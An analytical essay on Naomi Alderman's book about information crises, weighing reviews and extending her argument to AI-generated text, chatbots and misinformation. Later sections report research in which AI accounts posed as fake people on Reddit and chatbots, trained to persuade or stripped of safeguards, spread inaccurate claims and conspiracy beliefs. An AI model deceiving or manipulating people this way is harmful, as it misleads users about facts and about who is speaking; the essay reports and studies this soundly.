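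Alderman's model for online services is the public library. She introduces it through "The Book of Sand", a 1975 story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who buys a book with infinitely many pages and can never find the same page twice. He stops going out and hardly sleeps, and finally gets rid of the book by hiding it on a shelf in the National Library in Buenos Aires. Lillington, who calls the chapter wonderful, says that Alderman uses the story to explore the empty addictiveness of endless scrolling and offers the slower pleasures of the library as an antidote. Alderman imagines apps and services that, like a library, wouldn't try to sell people anything or keep them there for as long as possible.

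Taxes fund libraries, so they don't need to keep people from leaving, but a social media company earns more the longer its users stay. Building online services on the library model would therefore mean changing who pays for them, or passing laws that make the present model less profitable. Alderman wants new laws for the online world. European data protection law, which Britain kept after Brexit, already partly addresses one of her concerns, the permanent record of youthful mistakes, by letting people ask companies to erase information about them.

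Alderman went further in the BBC's *Information Crisis* (2025), an interview for the podcast *Radical with Amol Rajan*. She suggested a "checked internet", a part of the internet that would hold verified facts, as Wikipedia does. It would give people in her box pews the outside source they lack for settling what is true.

The comparison with Wikipedia needs qualifying, because Wikipedia's editors do not establish facts themselves. They require claims to have a reliable published source, so they depend on newspapers, publishers and universities to check the facts. Wikipedia does show that people who disagree can produce something trustworthy together. Feng Shi and colleagues (2019) estimated the politics of Wikipedia editors from the articles they had worked on, and found that teams mixing left and right tended to write better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. The mixed teams argued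 more, but Wikipedia's rules made them cite sources and settle on a text. A checked internet would need rules like these more than a list of approved facts, and it would need enough people to apply them to text that AI can now produce in any quantity.

### Why bans are not the answer

The BBC published the *Radical* interview, subtitled "Why Social Media Bans Aren't The Answer", on 18 December 2025, eight days after Australia barred under-16s from the main platforms. According to the BBC summary, Alderman's core argument is that people should put real-world connection first and resist the urge to move everything online. She told New Humanist that most people would not want to pass smartphones on to their children "in the way that they currently exist", which suggests that she would change the product before restricting who can use it. The rest of her argument also counts against a ban. If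 the crisis will last for decades, a ban only postpones a child's encounter with it and does nothing about the adults who do much of the quarrelling.

Australia's experience so far gives her some support. The Skeptic's *We can ban under 16s from social media* cites a student who knew of only three people removed from social media in a year group of more than 170, and reports that 70 per cent of parents told the regulator their children were still on the platforms. Britain nevertheless announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026. Index on Censorship's *Governments should be protecting free expression not banning social media for under-16s* (2026) calls the plan unworkable and warns that it could relieve technology companies of responsibility for moderating content. This warning is a stronger objection than poor enforcement. Enforcement can improve, but a ban that removes the pressure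 to make the platforms safer would leave them worse for everyone over 16.

### Manners against algorithms

Hedgecock likes the book's history but not its remedies. He quotes Alderman's advice to notice when someone is upset and her reminder to the lonely that "Your friends would like to hear from you", and finds both glib as a response to technology companies' targeted manipulation. He also thinks her faith in the BBC and public libraries is misplaced, because both face increasing financial and political pressure, and people who want further cuts argue that the public can now find information online. But Alderman is asking readers to defend institutions that are under pressure. A Goodreads reader makes a better criticism, pointing out that she defends the BBC much more ardently than the libraries she holds up as a model.

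His charge of glibness is harder to answer. He cites a study in which Yale psychologists analysed 12.7 million tweets and concluded that likes and shares fuelled aggression, since people whose outrage won approval expressed more of it later. If the platform rewards hostility, someone following Alderman's advice is talking to people who all have an incentive to be hostile.

Recent experiments give some idea of how much the design of a feed matters. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the opposing party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people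 who had seen more rated it about two points colder. Reordering the feed had this effect without anyone having to become more polite. The effect is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the United States.

Turning the algorithm off does less. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The type of feed made no detectable difference to their hostility towards the other party, though turning the algorithm on moved their views on some political issues to the right. Which posts people see seems to matter, and a chronological feed can contain plenty of hateful ones.

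Platforms can also apply Alderman's advice. Twitter once ran a trial that asked people about to post something offensive whether they wanted to reconsider. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues (2022) found that they cancelled 9 per cent of those posts and revised another 22 per cent. Alderman asks nearly the same question on Bluesky. Her advice is sound for individuals, but companies could do far more with it than she can, because they can put the question to every user before a post appears.

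### The afterword on business interests

In her afterword, "the thing I haven't talked about", Alderman writes that enormous business interests shape the present crisis. She says some of them spend money to worsen its normal problems for profit, and "bad actors" exploit those problems to create chaos. According to Esdaile, she calculates that an hour of a person's time on Facebook is worth 24.6 cents, or about 20p, to Mark Zuckerberg, and asks readers whether that hour is worth only that much to them.

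Lillington, who reported on technology for decades, admired the research behind *The Future* and wanted a whole book about this, though she concedes that it isn't fair to ask for a book Alderman deliberately didn't write. Alderman's first answer is that many people are already writing about these things. Lillington replies that they are mostly academics and journalists, who lack a successful science-fiction writer's influence on the people who build technology. But her own list of further reading includes two 2025 books on this subject, Cory Doctorow's *Enshittification* and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which supports Alderman's answer.

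Her second answer is that information crises happen anyway, even "very organically, driven by people just noticing for themselves". This is a sensible reason to study what the three periods have in common, but printing is a poor example of a crisis without profiteers. Printers were in business, and competition between them strongly affected which religious ideas spread, though they could not watch each reader and choose the next page accordingly. By leaving out the money, Alderman overstates how closely the present resembles the Reformation and how much of the solution is personal restraint.

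### The charge of false balance

A Goodreads reader who liked most of the book complains that it slides into "both-sides-ism" near the end, when Alderman tells the story of her friend. The reader grew up among conservatives and still spends a lot of time with them. The reader writes that Alderman and her friend both seem to be sensible people who enjoy an intellectual discussion, but that considering opponents' feelings is exhausting when they don't consider yours. Another reader finds the book's approach too uniform because it ignores what is particular to women's experience of the internet.

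Alderman answers this kind of criticism with the test she gave Ball, which judges people by what they do to advance their opinions. In the same interview with The New World, she applied it to the dispute over trans inclusion, one of the most bitter in Britain. She is a trans-inclusive feminist, but she doesn't think that women who disagree with her are hateful. She has no quarrel with someone who thinks carefully and writes a thoughtful piece, but she objects to people who tell outright lies, write in bad faith or use their money and power to make others' lives worse. She also concluded, while writing *The Power*, that no group's suffering excuses its members from the rules, and she applies this to both Israelis and Palestinians.

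Alderman's advice is less neutral than it first appears, and it does not imply that both sides are equally right. She points out that nobody now thinks Protestants or Catholics should be barred from certain toilets, and she thinks people who spend their money and influence on comparable restrictions should be ashamed. Her opponents would say that they are not punishing anyone for a belief, and that the dispute is about the rules for single-sex spaces. Catholics and Protestants could stop fighting once each could worship without the other. But when people disagree about a law that has to apply to everybody, it is much harder to separate holding an opinion from acting on it, and Alderman's test gives less guidance.

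It also doesn't help readers who want to know how much patience they owe exhausting opponents. Alderman's newsletter gives a better answer, with the condition that the friend must be committed to the friendship too. But under that condition, her advice offers little to people whose relatives or colleagues have no such commitment.

### Reviews and endorsements

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Jess Gately, a bookseller and editor, gave it five stars in The AU Review's *Don't Burn Anyone At the Stake Today is an insightful message*, calling it "a balm for our times" and praising its compassion above all. Esdaile thoroughly recommends it and considers the chapter of advice its most practical part, while Hedgecock objects to that chapter but recommends the book for its history. Lillington, the technology specialist, liked it least, and the headline of her Irish Times review calls it "enjoyable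 if uneven". She enjoyed the central thesis, but thought the conversational style worked better on the radio and that the essays needed more of the polish of Alderman's novels.

Hedgecock is right that the book's references are thin. It has at most four pages of notes and an eight-page bibliography. The first ten pages quote several historians but contain only one numbered note. This makes the book's claims harder to check than they should be, especially since it recommends checking facts.

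By January 2026, 149 people had rated the book on Goodreads, and 118 of them had given it four or five stars. Less enthusiastic reviewers called it repetitive or said it could have been a blog post. One objected that Alderman presents speculation as fact, citing her brisk treatment of printing in China and Korea.

The praise on the jacket and in the opening pages is a separate matter, since publishers select it. Penguin (2025) printed lines from Caitlin Moran, Oliver Burkeman and many others. Jon Ronson, who wrote a well-known book about public shaming, praises Alderman as a public intellectual without mentioning this book. The Guardian's line, which suggests that she should give Radio 4's next Reith Lectures, appears at the front of the first edition, so it is older than the published book and probably refers to the radio series. The Portobello Bookshop's listing shows that the paperback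 repeats this line below one from Stylist that does call the work a book.

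## What the argument implies for AI-generated content and misinformation

*Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today* contains very little about AI. Alderman mentions generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) once in her opening chapter, where she notes that people can do research "much, much more quickly" now that it exists. She is describing a mechanical change there, not a psychological one. She defends the BBC in "the rise in utter nonsense", and Hedgecock takes the "fast machine" in another later chapter's title to be the internet, though both titles would suit a discussion of AI. Neither Hedgecock's review nor Gately's in The AU Review mentions AI, and nor does Hachette's description of the American edition.

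Alderman has said more about AI outside the book. The BBC interview of December 2025 includes a seven-minute section headed "Scepticism about AI", and four days later, in the BBC's *What Do You Think About AI Using Your Writing?* (2025), she took a question about companies training models on her work. The book's copyright page forbids such training, but Penguin prints that notice in its books generally, so it isn't evidence of her own opinion. In her newsletter, she offered teenagers a five-step programme to prepare for work in the AI era, "in addition to not panicking". She evidently uses the technology but dislikes its prose. In December she explained what she puts in her ChatGPT settings to make it helpful, and a week later she continued what she calls a "roast" of some AI writing.

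Esdaile and The Stinging Fly both connect AI with Alderman's theory, but neither works out what would follow. Esdaile writes that the internet caused the present crisis and that the "explosion of AI into our lives" is now adding to it, although the passages he quotes from the book list only writing, printing and the internet. The Stinging Fly applies *The Future*'s argument about printing to social networks "and now AI".

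### Putting machine-written text through the chain

Applying Alderman's chain of causes to AI goes beyond what she argues in the book, but the first step, a surge of information, is easy to infer. Printing made text easier to copy, the web made it easier to distribute, and AI makes it easier to write, so the amount of plausible text should rise again.

The amount of AI-generated text online has risen a great deal. In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles published on the web since 2020. The detector classed about half of the newest ones as machine-written, although the share had stopped growing by then. Detectors make mistakes, and they are less reliable on text that a person and a model wrote together, which is now the usual case. In April 2025 the search company Ahrefs checked 900,000 new web pages and found some AI text on 74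 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent seemed to be entirely AI. Newspapers use it less. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) examined 186,000 articles from American papers and estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9 per cent.

But text can only overwhelm people if it reaches them, and Graphite also found that humans had written 86 per cent of the articles in Google's search results. Much of the new text is filler that hardly anyone reads, so the number of articles overstates how much AI has added to what people read.

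The middle of the argument applies less well to AI. Uncle Bob's posts showed his relatives what he really thought, but a machine-written article meant to attract advertising reveals nobody's opinions. AI text would therefore probably cause less of this particular distress than social media did, unless readers mistake it for a real person's words.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich disclosed that they had run AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape victim or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators found out only when the researchers told them. Anyone who read those comments learned something false about what other people believe, because the people who seemed to be speaking, unlike Alderman's Uncle Bob, didn't exist.

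AI-run accounts weaken Alderman's advice to remember that strangers are people. The question she puts to aggressive strangers on Bluesky is meant to make them feel some responsibility for a reader, but a program can produce a beautiful apology without anyone feeling anything. The literary scholar Ted Underwood has come across AI agents that run their own accounts, mostly on Bluesky. People often ask whether it is wrong to treat such a bot as a person, or wrong to be mean to it. Underwood thinks the discomfort these accounts cause is better understood as a problem of theatre, since they perform in front of a human audience.

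The advice to be polite still makes sense for a single exchange, because being cruel to an account that turns out to belong to a person may do real harm, while being polite to a bot wastes only a minute. It is much less practical against somebody who runs a thousand accounts, because the polite person will run out of time first. Another danger is that people who know bots exist can dismiss a human opponent as one. This is cruelty by Alderman's definition, because they are completely refusing to see the opponent as a human being.

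Her chapter on loneliness may apply to AI better than anything else in the book. In passages Esdaile quotes, she writes that people who need each other's knowledge less also respect and trust each other less, and warns that technology could become so good that people turn away from each other altogether. A chatbot that answers any question and never gets bored is an obvious candidate for such a technology. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less at the end. However, the participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

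### Checked sources and translation

If plausible text takes almost no effort to produce, a source that checks its facts ought to become more valuable. This inference supports Alderman's proposal for a checked internet, and some direct evidence supports it. Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell AI images from real photographs. This lowered their trust in news, including the paper's own. Yet they visited its site 2.5 per cent more often straight afterwards, and five months later about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

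Being valuable doesn't guarantee an income, though. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 Americans in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of Google searches without an AI summary, but in only 8 per cent of those with one. That October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, and attributed this partly to AI answers. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so by drawing readers away, AI companies could weaken a source they rely on for facts.

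Alderman told New Humanist that she hopes translation will help people care about strangers abroad, and this is the one place where AI clearly helps her argument. Machine translation does bring strangers into contact. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu (2019) found that a better translation system on eBay raised exports through the site by about 11 per cent. But people can trade without caring about each other, and Bob's relatives understood every word he wrote. Machine translation also spreads rubbish. Brian Thompson and colleagues at Amazon (2024) found that much of the web in less widely used languages consists of poor machine translations, often of low-quality English articles.

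AI may do more for understanding when it helps people with their tone. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase a message before it was sent. The partners of people who received these suggestions had a better conversation and became more willing to let the other side have its say. The suggestions didn't change people's views on gun control. This rephrasing is close to what Alderman does herself, and the study suggests that AI could supply some of the manners she finds missing online.

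### Harari's objection to the comparison with printing

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that comparing AI with the printing press is a mistake. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited conversation from a public event in London that October, he says people usually make such comparisons to play down the danger. People decide how to use a tool, such as whether to use nuclear energy for cheap electricity or bombs, but AI can make decisions by itself, which in his view makes it an agent. He argued this at length in *Nexus* (2024). In a discussion of that book with the presenter Emily Maitlis, he added that AI can invent medicines, weapons and strategies (Paul and Maitlis, *Yuval Noah Harari*). A printing press could only print what people had written, such as Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus Maleficarum*.

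Harari doesn't object to the history, and in *Nexus* he uses the *Malleus* to show that printing spread delusions as readily as knowledge. He told Maitlis that the scientific revolution came from associations and publishers that paid to separate truth from falsehood, which is necessary because research is expensive and lies are cheap to produce. This is very close to Alderman's view of how a crisis ends.

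If Harari is right that AI is an agent, Alderman's comparison with earlier crises still holds for readers. People who don't know what to believe will be anxious whoever wrote the words, and institutions will still take a long time to catch up. But the comparison is no longer reassuring. Europeans had about three centuries to get used to a hand press that hardly changed, and they were fighting other people, who eventually became exhausted, whereas software doesn't tire. Alderman is hopeful because humanity came through two earlier crises, but neither writing nor printing could act on its own to prevent a settlement.

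Alderman thinks printing made a private relationship with the Bible possible. AI also reverses this, because a chatbot puts an interpreter back between the reader and the text. A Protestant who asks a chatbot what a verse means is using it much like a priest. Harari similarly expects AI to take over "everything made of words", including any faith in which a text has the final authority.

For misinformation, however, Harari's contrast is too sharp for now. People and companies ask for most of the AI text on the web, usually to make money, so AI is their tool in his sense. He seems to accept this in practice. He said in London that humans are still in control, and he told Maitlis that governments should hold companies liable for what their algorithms promote, which would be pointless if nobody at the company could change the algorithms.

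### One source for everything

Alderman's theory assumes that people face information overload largely unaided. Jennifer Edmond, a professor at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that overload instead drives people to seek a single source they can trust, and that language models increasingly fill that role. This would relieve some of the anxiety Alderman describes. Whether it also makes people better informed depends on how accurate the models are.

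The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test on news in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and marked about 3,000 answers. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major factual errors or were out of date. Some answers named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

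These were the assistants available in May and June 2025, and their makers have since replaced all of them. They were already improving, as the BBC found significant problems in 37 per cent of its share of the later answers, down from 51 per cent in an earlier round. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots got worse over the same period. The ten it tested repeated false claims then in circulation 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before, mainly because they had stopped declining to answer.

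Nobody has checked Uncle Bob's posts to the same standard, and an assistant with these error rates may well be more reliable than he is, so the results don't show that AI is making people worse informed overall. They do give some support to Alderman's prediction that things will get worse before they get better, because people have started to rely on a new authority before it is dependable. The early printers Adrian Johns studied were in much the same position, but they took generations to become dependable, while the assistants have improved within months.

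### Persuasion in both directions

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots change political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement about it before and after. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use added up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive version shifted people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

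The most persuasive method was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When they told GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. This is a small-scale information crisis, in which one person faces more claims than they can check. But the people in the experiment responded by agreeing, whereas Alderman expects overloaded people to become anxious and angry. Chatbots might cause a different harm from the one she predicts, in which people share false beliefs without quarrelling over them.

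The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. A campaign would first have to get voters to spend several minutes talking politics with its chatbot. In a related study, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only about four points towards her, though the effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

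The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) later found that the conversations worked just as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than any trust in machines.

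This is good news for anyone who fears a new Reformation, since hardly any other method changes such beliefs for long. Alderman asks her readers to argue in roughly the same way, patiently, knowing the details of the other person's theory and not despising them for holding it. In January 2026, however, Costello and colleagues published an experiment that tested the reverse, in which GPT-4o argued either for or against conspiracy theories that 2,724 Americans were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model was as good at creating belief as at reducing it, and the ordinary version gave very similar results. People liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a second conversation could reverse the beliefs it had created.

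Whether chatbots make things worse before things get better therefore depends a good deal on the instructions companies give them, and so on what those companies have to gain, a subject Alderman left to her afterword. Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, calls AI's assault on reality "an opportunistic infection", a term for illnesses that take hold when the body's defences are already weak. If he is right, restoring trustworthy institutions would do more good than trying to stop fakes. Wanless, on the Carnegie Endowment podcast, similarly warns that efforts to tame information often do more harm than good.

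### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that AI will make little difference to misinformation because a lack of supply never limited its spread. The web already holds far more falsehood than anyone could read, but most people see little of it, and the few who see a lot seek it out because it suits what they already think. Producing more of it, or a more polished version, doesn't increase the number of people who want it.

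Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supported them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a video or giving it a false caption. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

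This is a serious objection to the simplest extension of Alderman's theory, in which AI produces more text and more text causes more conflict. It is a weaker objection to the theory itself, because the crisis she describes doesn't depend on falsehood. Uncle Bob was sincere, and so were the neighbours who disagreed about the Eucharist. When she told The New World that the next few decades could be "rocky as hell", she wasn't assuming that fakes would be widespread.

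The sceptics' evidence also comes mainly from content that people scroll past. In 2024 few voters talked to chatbots about politics, and later persuasion experiments suggest that a conversation changes minds far more than a fake picture does. Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about demand may not apply in the same way to assistants, because someone who asks one an ordinary question about the news may get misinformation without looking for it.
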